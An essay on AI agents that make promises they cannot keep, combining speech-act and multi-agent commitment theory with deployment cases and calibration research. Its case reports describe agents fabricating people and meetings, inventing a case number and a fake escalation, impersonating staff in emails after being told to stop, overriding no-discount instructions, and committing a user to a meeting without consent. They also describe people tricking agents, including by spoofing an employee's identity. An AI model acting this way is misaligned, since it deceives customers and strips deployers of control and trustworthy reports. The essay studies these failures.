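# AI agents that make commitments they cannot keep

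## What a commitment is, and six ways an agent can be unable to keep one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment system, often over many steps. Companies now use agents to take orders, answer complaints, book appointments and negotiate with suppliers. These agents regularly tell people what will happen next, for example, that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, a refund will go out tonight or someone will call back. People act on these statements by staying home for the parcel or by no longer looking for another supplier. Some of the statements are about things the agent has no way to bring about, and people can't tell which ones from the wording.

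The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. The scaffold stores the agent's instructions and memory, connects its tools, uses a scheduler to wake it at set times, and holds certain steps until a person approves them. The deployer is the person or company that puts the agent to work and on whose behalf it speaks. A commitment is a statement that leads someone to rely on a future action: a promise, a scheduled action or an accepted obligation. Authority is the permission the deployer has given the agent to make commitments on the deployer's behalf.

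In an invented case, a customer's heater fails in January, and the customer writes to the shop that sold it. The shop's agent replies, "I will bring a new heater to your flat by 3 pm on Thursday and refund the old one." This would be an ordinary promise from a shop assistant with a van and a till. Whether the agent can keep it depends on facts about the shop and the agent's scaffold that the customer cannot see.

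### What a promiser takes for granted

The philosopher John Searle gave the standard analysis of promising in *The structure of illocutionary acts*, a chapter of his book *Speech Acts* (1969). He set out nine conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a promise with nothing wrong with it. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev, 2019) lists them all. The speaker and hearer can communicate normally. The speaker expresses some content, which is a future act of their own. The hearer would prefer that the speaker do the act, and the speaker believes this. It is not already obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker intends to do it, and intends the words to create an obligation. The speaker also intends the hearer to understand all this from the words' conventional meaning, and the words are correct for the purpose under the rules of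 the language.

The intention to do the act is the first half of what Searle calls the sincerity condition. The second half, as Mendoza explains in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, is the belief that the act is possible. The intention entails the belief. For example, nobody can intend to be in both Leeds and Lisbon at noon while knowing it is impossible.

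But a belief can be false, and Mendoza argues that Searle's list falls short because a speaker can sincerely promise an act that cannot be carried out. Mendoza would require the promised act to be stated literally and explicitly. That does little for the heater, where the wording is already explicit. Searle and Vanderveken (1985) offer a better repair in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*. They treat the ability to perform the act as a "preparatory condition", a fact about the world that the speaker presupposes in making the promise. If the speaker lacks that ability, the promise may still commit them, but it is defective. They add that a speaker cannot consistently make a promise while denying that they can keep it.

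A promise that the speaker has no means to keep is still a promise, but a faulty one. It misleads the hearer about both what will happen and what the speaker can do now.

### Singh's four slots

Whether a language model has intentions or beliefs in Searle's sense is disputed. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which independent programs interact, found a way to describe commitments without settling such questions. Munindar Singh, who developed much of the theory, reviews it in *Commitments in multiagent systems*. Earlier researchers had tried to define commitments by the parties' beliefs and intentions. Singh treats a commitment as a public relation between two parties that exists whatever either of them thinks. If Bianca offers Alessia a camera only to keep her from buying elsewhere, and Alessia suspects this, Bianca is still committed and Alessia can still complain.

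The usual notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, action). *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives the reading: the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the action if the condition holds. (Singh uses "commitment" for the relation; in the sense defined above, it is the statement that creates the relation.) The heater sentence creates two of them, supposing that the shop wants the old heater back before it pays:

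- C(shop, customer, *true*, new heater at the flat by 3 pm on Thursday)
- C(shop, customer, old heater returned, price refunded)

The word *true* in the condition slot means there is nothing to wait for. Writing the two separately matters because an on-time delivery does not settle the refund.

The debtor must be a party that can perform the commitment or get others to. Here the debtor is the shop, though whose promise it is in law is a separate question. Searle and Vanderveken point out that you can't promise another person's act, but you can promise to see to it that they do it. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, has a notation for this arrangement that nests one commitment inside another, in which the seller commits to the buyer that, once the buyer pays, a shipper will be committed to deliver. A shop that depends on a courier needs the courier's commitment as well as its own.

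The creditor is the party to whom the debtor owes the action, and the agent has to keep track of who that is. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four slots for assistants that serve a whole team in a shared chat. In its experiment, an agent promises one colleague something, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and then another colleague who has no authority to cancel the promise tells the agent not to bother. Without instructions on who may cancel, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. In the heater case, a neighbour who writes that the customer no longer needs the delivery does not release the shop from its commitment.

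A condition is useful only if someone notices when it comes true. Once it does, the debtor must act, and the commitment is either satisfied or violated. If the old heater never comes back, the refund commitment expires.

For agents that work in text, the action slot is the most likely source of commitments they cannot keep. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, argues that the state of the world must determine whether a debtor has kept a commitment, and observes that a debtor can create a commitment just by speaking but cannot always discharge one that way. For example, telling a customer that a refund is on its way does not pay the refund. Singh also allows that someone may commit to "making the sky green". The logic in Singh (2008), *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, excludes commitments to a contradiction, but none of its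 axioms requires the debtor to be able to do what it commits to.

*Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) supplies the missing requirement by defining a commitment as safe when the debtor has established enough control to guarantee that it can discharge the commitment. Before committing, an agent should consider the actions it can take and the help that others have committed to give it. For the shop's agent, those are its own tools and the courier's confirmed booking.

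### Forecasts, offers and relayed messages

Much of what an agent tells a customer about a delivery can be a forecast rather than a promise, such as "The heater should reach you by 3 pm on Thursday." Searle and Vanderveken class a prediction as an assertion about the future, and a promise includes one, since whoever promises to do something is also committed to the claim that it will happen. Singh's 2008 paper draws a similar line between practical commitments, which concern what the committed party will do, and dialectical ones, which concern what is or will be true. If the heater doesn't arrive on time, an agent that only made a forecast owes the customer a correction and perhaps an explanation, but an agent that promised the delivery still owes the heater.

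"I can have one with you by Thursday, if you would like it" is an offer, which Searle and Vanderveken analyse as a promise conditional on the hearer's acceptance. The offer becomes binding only when the customer accepts, so the agent has to be able to keep it then, and by that time the last heater may be gone.

An agent that says "the warehouse tells me that a driver will come by 3 pm" is passing on someone else's commitment. Wei and colleagues treat a second-hand report that a coworker has cancelled a request as evidence of what the coworker did, and say the agent should check it with that coworker. A relayed promise should be treated the same way. It is worth something if the warehouse did say it, and the agent is responsible for reporting it accurately.

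Phrasing alone does not settle which of these a customer has received, because what the words commit a speaker to depends on convention. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of a price quote. A stockbroker's quote reports the last trade, while a merchant's is an offer to sell, good for thirty days between businesses or for perhaps a minute on an airline's website. Convention can also make a promise non-binding. Ogleznev cites the linguist Inge Egner's work on some West African cultures, in which a speaker may say "I will come to the ceremony" out of regard for the hearer while both understand that no obligation follows. A customer in a cold flat shares no such understanding with a shop's agent, and will probably take "by 3 pm on Thursday" at face value.

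### Unable or unwilling

An agent may also break a commitment it could have kept. Suppose the shop's agent has a refund tool, permission to use it and money in the account, but also has an instruction to keep refunds low, and never issues the refund it promised. To the customer, this looks the same as if the agent had no refund tool. Searle's analysis distinguishes the two cases by intention, which an unwilling promiser lacks but an unable one may have.

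Singh's overbooked airline falls between them. It sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, so it is committed to every ticket holder. It could seat any one of them but not all 120, so it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, because it may have good evidence that twenty people won't show up.

The distinction between inability and unwillingness is useful for AI agents because most inability can be found before the agent writes anything, by reading the list of tools, the spending limit and the stock table. Unwillingness shows up only in what an agent does, and it raises hard questions about what goes on inside the model.

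### Six kinds of inability

The simplest reason an agent can be unable to keep a commitment is that it has no body. A language model cannot bring anything to anyone's flat unless its scaffold controls a robot, so it cannot keep the promise in the heater sentence, taken literally. Claudius, a shopkeeping agent that Anthropic ran in its office, made the same kind of commitment when it offered to deliver goods in person. But the customer hardly minds who carries the box, and a shop with a courier contract can still have the heater delivered. In that case, the agent can honestly write "I will arrange for a courier to bring it."

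To keep a commitment, an agent also needs a suitable tool. An agent that can look up delivery slots may be unable to book one. It may also be able to read the order database but not write to it, so it can tell the customer exactly what the old heater cost but can't refund the money.

The lack of a later turn is less obvious to people used to dealing with other people. A language model computes only when the scaffold calls it, which in an ordinary chat window happens only when the user sends a message. Such an agent cannot "get back to you at five", because nothing will call it then. If it books the courier during the conversation, Thursday may go as planned without the agent running again. But if the courier cancels that morning, or the old heater arrives at the warehouse the following week and the refund falls due, something has to start the agent again and give it a record of what it said.

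An agent that gets a later turn may still not use it to keep its promise. Wei and colleagues' agents got a turn after every event in the chat and were told when it was time to act. Yet without instructions about cancellation, the six models dropped uncancelled promises in 8% to 64% of runs. Some of these failures occurred because one task left out the text that the agent was supposed to post, and several models sensibly asked for it. The rest still suggest that a scheduler alone is not enough.

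An agent may have every tool it needs but lack the money or stock to keep its commitment. The shop may have sold its last heater, or the account that pays refunds may be empty. Stock and balances also change by the hour, so a stock check on Monday does not show that a heater will be there on Thursday; only a reservation does. As in the airline example, an agent can also make promises that it could keep individually but not all together, such as promising Thursday delivery to 120 customers when the vans can make only 100 deliveries.

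An agent may have the tools and money to keep a promise but lack the authority to make it. Suppose the old heater cost £180 and the shop lets its agent refund up to £50 without a manager's approval. Even if the payment system would accept a larger refund, the agent would not have permission to promise one. The reverse happens when a deployer tells an agent it may issue refunds but never connects the payment system. Some speech acts fail if the speaker lacks the right standing. Searle and Vanderveken give the example of excommunication, which has no effect unless the speaker holds the required office. An unauthorised promise of a refund is more troublesome because the customer cannot see the agent's limit and may rely on the promise.

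Finally, keeping the commitment may be illegal. If a safety regulator has ordered the replacement model off the market, the shop cannot legally supply it, even if it has stock and the manager approves. Because this obstacle lies outside the deployment, the scaffold can at most make sure the agent knows about it, for instance by removing recalled products from the catalogue.

### One sentence in two shops

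Most of these obstacles come from the scaffold and the business behind it, so two shops can run the same model and receive the same complaint, yet differ in which commitments their agents can keep. Suppose one shop's agent has only a chat window and a product catalogue. The other shop's agent can also book couriers, reserve stock, issue refunds of up to £200, and use a scheduler that stores a list of open promises.

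| Obstacle | Chat window and catalogue | Connected shop |
|---|---|---|
| No body | Cannot bring the heater or send anyone | A courier brings it |
| No suitable tool | Cannot book a delivery or pay a refund | Can do both |
| No later turn | Runs only when the customer writes | Wakes on Thursday, and when the old heater comes back |
| No money or stock | Sees a catalogue page, which may be out of date | Reserves a heater before promising it |
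| No authority | May give information only | May refund the £180 |
| Legal bar | Cannot supply a recalled model | Cannot supply a recalled model |

In the connected shop, the agent can reserve a heater, book the courier and then write that a new heater will come by 3 pm on Thursday, with the refund to follow once the old one is back. The courier could still break down, but the agent has already arranged the delivery it is promising. In the other shop, the agent cannot book deliveries or pay refunds, so it would have no basis for the same promise. It can instead tell the customer that it cannot do these things and how to reach a member of staff who can.

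The same model may run in both shops. Training can teach it once and for all that it has no body. But it can learn only from the scaffold, at the time it writes, whether this shop's refund tool has a limit of £50 or £200 and whether anything will start the agent again on Thursday.

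## What deployed agents have promised

Companies have put AI agents in charge of real shops since 2025, and some have published what the agents told customers. The most detailed accounts involve Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems and has had agents run vending machines, a shop and a café. Other cases come from personal assistants and customer service agents.

### The vending machine at Anthropic

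Claudius, the agent that offered to deliver goods in person, ran a small fridge with a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* names the model as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and prints part of its instructions. Under these instructions, Claudius owned the vending machine, was supposed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They included the statement "You are a digital agent" and a note that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, take notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs for help with physical work.

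On the morning of 1 April, Claudius announced that it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body. Its instructions included that fact and the option of paying someone from Andon Labs to carry the goods.

The trouble had begun the previous afternoon, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. After the offer to deliver, Anthropic employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel, and Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place,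 in which it was told that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The setup misled Claudius in places, for example by describing its Slack messages as email. But it was accurate about Claudius not having a body, and Claudius still made a promise that required one.

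For a time Claudius also told customers to use the payment app Venmo to send money to an account it had made up. The instruction implied a promise that anyone who paid would get their order. The shop did take payments through Venmo, but Claudius gave out the wrong account details. Anthropic does not report whether anyone sent money to the invented account.

Some of Claudius's other commitments were within its power to keep. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop honored those prices at a loss. Claudius also announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, after an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, but it was issuing them again within days. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, so Claudius may have lost track of the decision.

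Later in 2025 Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a better-equipped shop, with a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering and a reminder tool. Claudius still needed a person to make purchases. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and served as chief executive. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions required Cash's approval.

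A product engineer asked whether Claudius would contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions at the January price. If that price was above $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. The shop could probably have afforded this, because even if the price had doubled it would have owed only $260. But the Onion Futures Act, an obscure US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the law.

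An employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed off, saying that the job would need approval from Cash, the chief executive, anyway. Cash's approval would not have made the wage legal.

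Claudius overstepped again when it wrongly treated a vote on the chief executive's name as an election for the job and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. Anthropic's staff had to take back control and give it to Cash. The shop did improve at ordinary trade, and Anthropic reports that prices and delivery times became more realistic once it made Claudius research both before answering.

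### Happy Hour

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. Its agents, which ran on six models, had dealt with more than 500 people and made over $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, whom to buy from and what to charge, while people at Andon Labs helped with ordering and restocking. The agents' goal was to make a profit. Some also had explicit instructions not to give discounts, but gave them anyway.

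One agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, launched a Happy Hour in which everything cost a dollar, including expensive special orders. A customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit, but when he asked it to redo the sum, it agreed to $50,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. After $13 of other orders, Ben had $48,987 of credit left.

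The shop could have covered a single $50 credit, but not $50,000, which is more than three times what all seven machines had ever sold. Like the overbooked airline, the agent promised more than it could deliver, but it had no evidence that some of the credits would go unclaimed.

During the same Happy Hour, another customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, and the agent added one to the order for $1. Someone then asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, and it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It put the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against $40 of revenue and a balance of roughly $1,001. It also listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although it had let Ben pay with credit. The agent eventually cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. Andon Labs does not say what became of Ben's credit.

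A person who asks a snack machine for a truck is unlikely to rely on the answer, so the sale is better evidence of the agent's judgement than of harm to customers. The message to Andon Labs is more informative because it shows that, once somebody raised the question, the agent could work out that its promises would bankrupt it.

In another deployment, the fault lay in the scaffold, which showed agents only the names of Slack users. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A real employee might have had the authority to approve such a sale, but the agent could not tell the two apart. The sale did not go through because a person at Andon Labs had to make the final purchase. A human reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent told MIT it was ready to move quickly on licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended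 to have $1 million to spend. Other agents in the fleet made up a purchasing tool and a safety inspection report when people asked about them.

### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses with human staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna. According to the company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna hired people because it needed them. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for speech.

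Luna could describe its own limits well. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a web page in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, lists what Luna controls, including the bank account, email, hiring and scheduling. It also lists what Luna lacks, starting with "A body". According to the page, Luna asks the staff or its board when it needs physical work done.

Luna told an NBC News reporter over the phone that the shop sold tea, which it did not. Minutes after the call, it sent a correction that said "I don't know why I said that," according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the text system was much more reliable than the voice system. But Luna's first written reply to NBC News had also been wrong. It listed "signing the lease" among the agent's duties, which by law required a human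 notary. Neither statement was a promise, but a customer might cross town for the tea, and a landlord might spend weeks negotiating with an agent that says it can sign.

RetailWire reports that Luna also neglected to schedule anyone to work on the shop's opening day. Announcing an opening day commits a shop to being open that day. Luna had employees and controlled their schedules, so none of the six kinds of inability explains this failure.

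The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini (AP, 2026). Baristas make the coffee, and Mona does the hiring and ordering. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, so the company is responsible for their wages even if Mona runs out of money.

Mona sold some commitments. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a startup paid $317 for a pastry to carry its name for three months. The café can provide both while it is open, but Andon Labs, which deployed Mona, decides whether it will still exist in three months. Andon Labs had not settled its plans when Mona made the three-month promise, and AP noted that it was unclear how long the experiment would last.

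In the first week of stocking up, Andon Labs' AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for its Stockholm café, which had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Andon Labs' account of both purchases in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The café could pay for the eggs, so Mona broke no promise to the supplier. But an agent that doesn't know the kitchen has no stove could just as easily promise customers food that the staff can't cook.

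Mona missed deadlines with its main wholesaler five times and made up for it with expensive emergency orders from a grocery service. One of these arrived at 5 am, and a barista had to come in on a day off to receive it. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) includes a visitor's account of the early deliveries.

Many official services in Sweden require BankID, an electronic identity for individual people that an agent cannot have. Mona applied for outdoor seating through a police website that did not ask for BankID. Mona included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

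Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a person. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same in another employee's name. Any promise in such an email makes an employee appear responsible for keeping it, without the employee's knowledge. Mona had the tools to send the emails but not the permission.

When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Willison objects that the suppliers and the police never chose to take part in the experiment. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they were doing their ordinary jobs and had to act on what Mona sent them.

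### Promises to the public

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address, as Sataua reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). When the buyer arrived late one night in September 2026, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was not there and knew nothing about the deal.

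Muse has no body, so it could arrange a handover only by committing Robb to be at home. As with the heater shop's courier, it needed Robb's agreement first, and a single message could have settled the matter. It is less clear whether Muse also lacked authority. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating, and that Muse might have overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Robb was trying Muse out as a self-described guinea pig, but the buyer only wanted a keyboard. The two made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

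Customer service agents often promise that something will happen after the conversation ends. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator in Washington state, spent days asking Meta's support agent to change the name on a Facebook page, which was holding up payments. The local news station KIRO 7 calls the agent Llama, after Meta's family of models. When Fisk Bennett asked whether it was really escalating the problem, the agent insisted that it was, said a person should respond soon and gave him a case number. When he then asked whether it had made the ticket up, the agent admitted that the number was fake and offered to try creating a real support request.

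*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that this agent could not pass a case to a person at all. If it lacked the tool to do so, its offer of a real request may have been as empty as its first promise. The confession is weak evidence by itself, because Fisk Bennett's question had suggested the answer and the model could have invented the admission just as it can invent a ticket. But the problem did last about a month, until KIRO 7 was interviewing Fisk Bennett about it. Fisk Bennett has filed a complaint with the state's attorney general.

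An agent that promises to do work itself and report back can keep that promise only if it gets a later turn. In Andon Labs' fleet, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet told its chief executive agent that it was researching a gym partnership and wrote, "Will have proposal within 2 hours." This promise would have been impossible to keep in an ordinary chat window, but the agents in that deployment messaged one another and worked together for months, so this one may well have had the turns it needed. Andon Labs does not report whether the proposal arrived.

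In July 2026 Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, shut down its customer service agent after the agent confirmed incorrect subscription terms to a customer. The company had emailed the customer that their subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo, and the new price still bought 48 rolls. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* recounts that when the customer queried the change, the agent apologised for "unclear messaging" and replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to the wrong figures. The company sent the customer a correction and said it had fixed the cause. The news site SmartCompany first reported the story, and headlines called the agent's reply a lie.

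This case does not fit any of the six kinds of inability. The agent confirmed a price that its deployer had announced by mistake, and nothing physical or technical would have stopped the company from charging it. "Lying" is probably too strong as well, because the agent repeated what the company's own email said. Neither Mitchell nor CXM reports which model it was or whether it could see the correct price. The agent should have checked the price if it could, and otherwise passed the question to a person. In April 2025, the support agent for Cursor, a coding tool, told users that working on more than one device broke a security policy. No such policy existed, and this agent was not repeating a mistake by its company.

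### What the incident reports leave out

Many of the customers in these stories were trying to make the agent fail. Anthropic says its employees immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day to trick its agents at every deployment, which it welcomed as free safety testing, though it conceded that they might make the results less realistic. Anthropic later lent Claudius to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Such tests show what determined people can get an agent to promise, but ordinary customers rarely make requests like asking for a thousand discounted credits.

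Agents also gave false assurances to people who were not trying to trick them. Fisk Bennett wanted a name changed, and the buyer of the keyboard asked only where to collect it.

A bigger gap is that nobody has published a count of the promises that agents kept. Andon Labs' $14,000 of sales presumably includes many orders that arrived as agreed, and Anthropic says that Claudius became reliable at finding goods and completing honest sales in the second phase. Without a total, it is unclear whether Claudius broke one promise in ten or one in a thousand. The rate is also unknown for Muse, whose downloads soared after its launch and which made the news for one pickup.

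Incident databases do not fill this gap, since they depend on the same press coverage. The entry on Luna in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) draws on news articles and classifies the shop as an incident partly because Luna gave false accounts of its own actions. Reporters are drawn to a shop run by an AI, but they usually do not cover a support agent that promises a refund nobody pays, and the customer may give up without telling anyone.

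The deployer can miss broken promises too. Andon Labs uses other AI models to monitor its agents, but these models process only a short stretch of messages at a time and often cannot check whether a statement is true. They could miss an agent falsely telling a customer that an order is on its way. When a person blocks the last step, as with the MacBooks, nobody finds out whether the agent would have gone through with the deal.

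The best-documented cases are also the oldest, and the models in them have since had several successors. Even the improvement between the two phases of Project Vend is hard to interpret, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and its staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

It is rarely clear from a transcript why an agent made a promise. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from hallucination and forgetfulness. The Happy Hour agent may not have understood what it could afford until someone asked, or it may have agreed to each sale because the customer wanted it to. Its cheerful messages to Ben would have looked the same either way.

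## The view that agents misjudge their own abilities

The simplest explanation for a promise an agent can't keep is that the agent misjudged its abilities. On this view, the Happy Hour agent was like a new builder who promises to finish a roof by Friday without knowing how long roofs take. Such a promise is sincere in Searle's sense but based on a false belief.

The view predicts that agents overestimate their chances of success but choose sensibly given those estimates. If both predictions are true, an agent with better estimates would break fewer commitments without any change to how it makes decisions.

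### How to measure a self-estimate

Researchers mostly test how well agents judge their own abilities by asking an agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing its answer with the result. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did early work of this kind at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Of the answers to which a model gave an 80% chance, about 80% were right. They also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The models did this well and partly generalized to new tasks, though their probabilities were less reliable there.

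An agent that serves the public constantly gets new kinds of request, and keeping a promise usually takes many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, therefore ask agents to estimate P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", before, during and after a task. A promise rests on the estimate before the task. If the estimate falls during the task, the agent could warn the customer of a delay. The estimate afterwards affects whether the agent reports the job as done.

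An agent's estimates of its own success can be overconfident, or they can discriminate poorly between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail. Overconfidence is the amount by which the agent's average predicted chance of success exceeds its actual success rate. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

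The table shows two invented agents that try the same four jobs, with the same results.

| Job | Result | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a courier | Done | 95% | 50% |
| Refund a card payment | Done | 85% | 50% |
| Trace a lost parcel | Failed | 75% | 50% |
| Find a rare spare part | Failed | 65% | 50% |
| Average | 50% done | 80% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | | 30 points | 0 points |
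| Discrimination (AUROC) | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agent B predicts its average success rate correctly, but it can't tell a customer which jobs it will finish. Agent A ranks the jobs perfectly by how likely it is to finish them, although it greatly overestimates its chances.

### When a promise is worth making

How much these errors matter depends on the stakes. Suppose a kept promise earns the shop 10 and a broken one costs it 20. If the chance of keeping the promise is *p*, its expected value is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: if failure costs λ times as much as success earns, the agent should go ahead only when its chance of success is at least λ/(1 + λ). Here λ is 2. If a broken promise cost 100, λ would be 10 and the agent would need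 about a 91% chance.

An agent that believes it has a 77% chance of success expects to gain 3.1 from making the promise, so it does. If its true chance is 22%, the promise loses 13.4 on average, because the agent applied the rule correctly to a wrong estimate. Both percentages come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Gemini gave the 77% estimate after finishing the work. Before the work, when an agent would have to make the promise, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, which would give an expected gain of 9.7.

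With a two-thirds threshold, agent A in the table promises the first three jobs, keeps two promises and breaks one, so the shop earns nothing. A deployer who knew A's record could raise the threshold to 80%. Agent A would then promise only the courier and the refund, and the shop would earn 20. No threshold helps agent B, which promises either all four jobs or none. A deployer can use past results to correct for overconfidence, but can't recover distinctions missing from the agent's estimates.

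### Estimates before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested both predictions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They began with 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Before writing any code, each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt. The researchers told the model that failing a task it had predicted it would solve would be a very serious mistake. Each model then attempted the tasks in separate runs.

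Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models from OpenAI and Meta did no better on either measure than less capable ones. Anthropic's Claude models improved with capability, but most of them were worse than several of the GPT and Llama models at predicting which tasks they would solve.

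Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to real commitments. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. A contract paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result and its running profit. All of this stayed in view for later offers. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Half the tasks had been solved by every model and half by none, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn 50 cents per offer. The experiment covered all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

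Experiencing failure helped some models much more than others. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, which is the right share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. On the ninth offer, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. The improvement came mainly from declining more offers. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no better at telling which tasks it could do, but it had stopped accepting the ones it doubted it could do.

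The models' choices also fit their stated probabilities. Each model kept fairly consistently to a cut-off, accepting contracts above it and declining those below. From these cut-offs Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model valued money. At the cut-off *p*, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if its profit so far is *w* and *u* is the value it places on a given profit, then

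*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Every model was estimated to prefer more money to less and to be averse to risk. The equation gives a preference for more money for any cut-offs between 0% and 100%, so the fact that the models kept to their cut-offs is better evidence of sensible choice. But the prompt asked for the probability and the decision on the same line, which may have encouraged the models to make them match.

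Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 longer tasks, in which the agent fixes a reported fault in a real software project using up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

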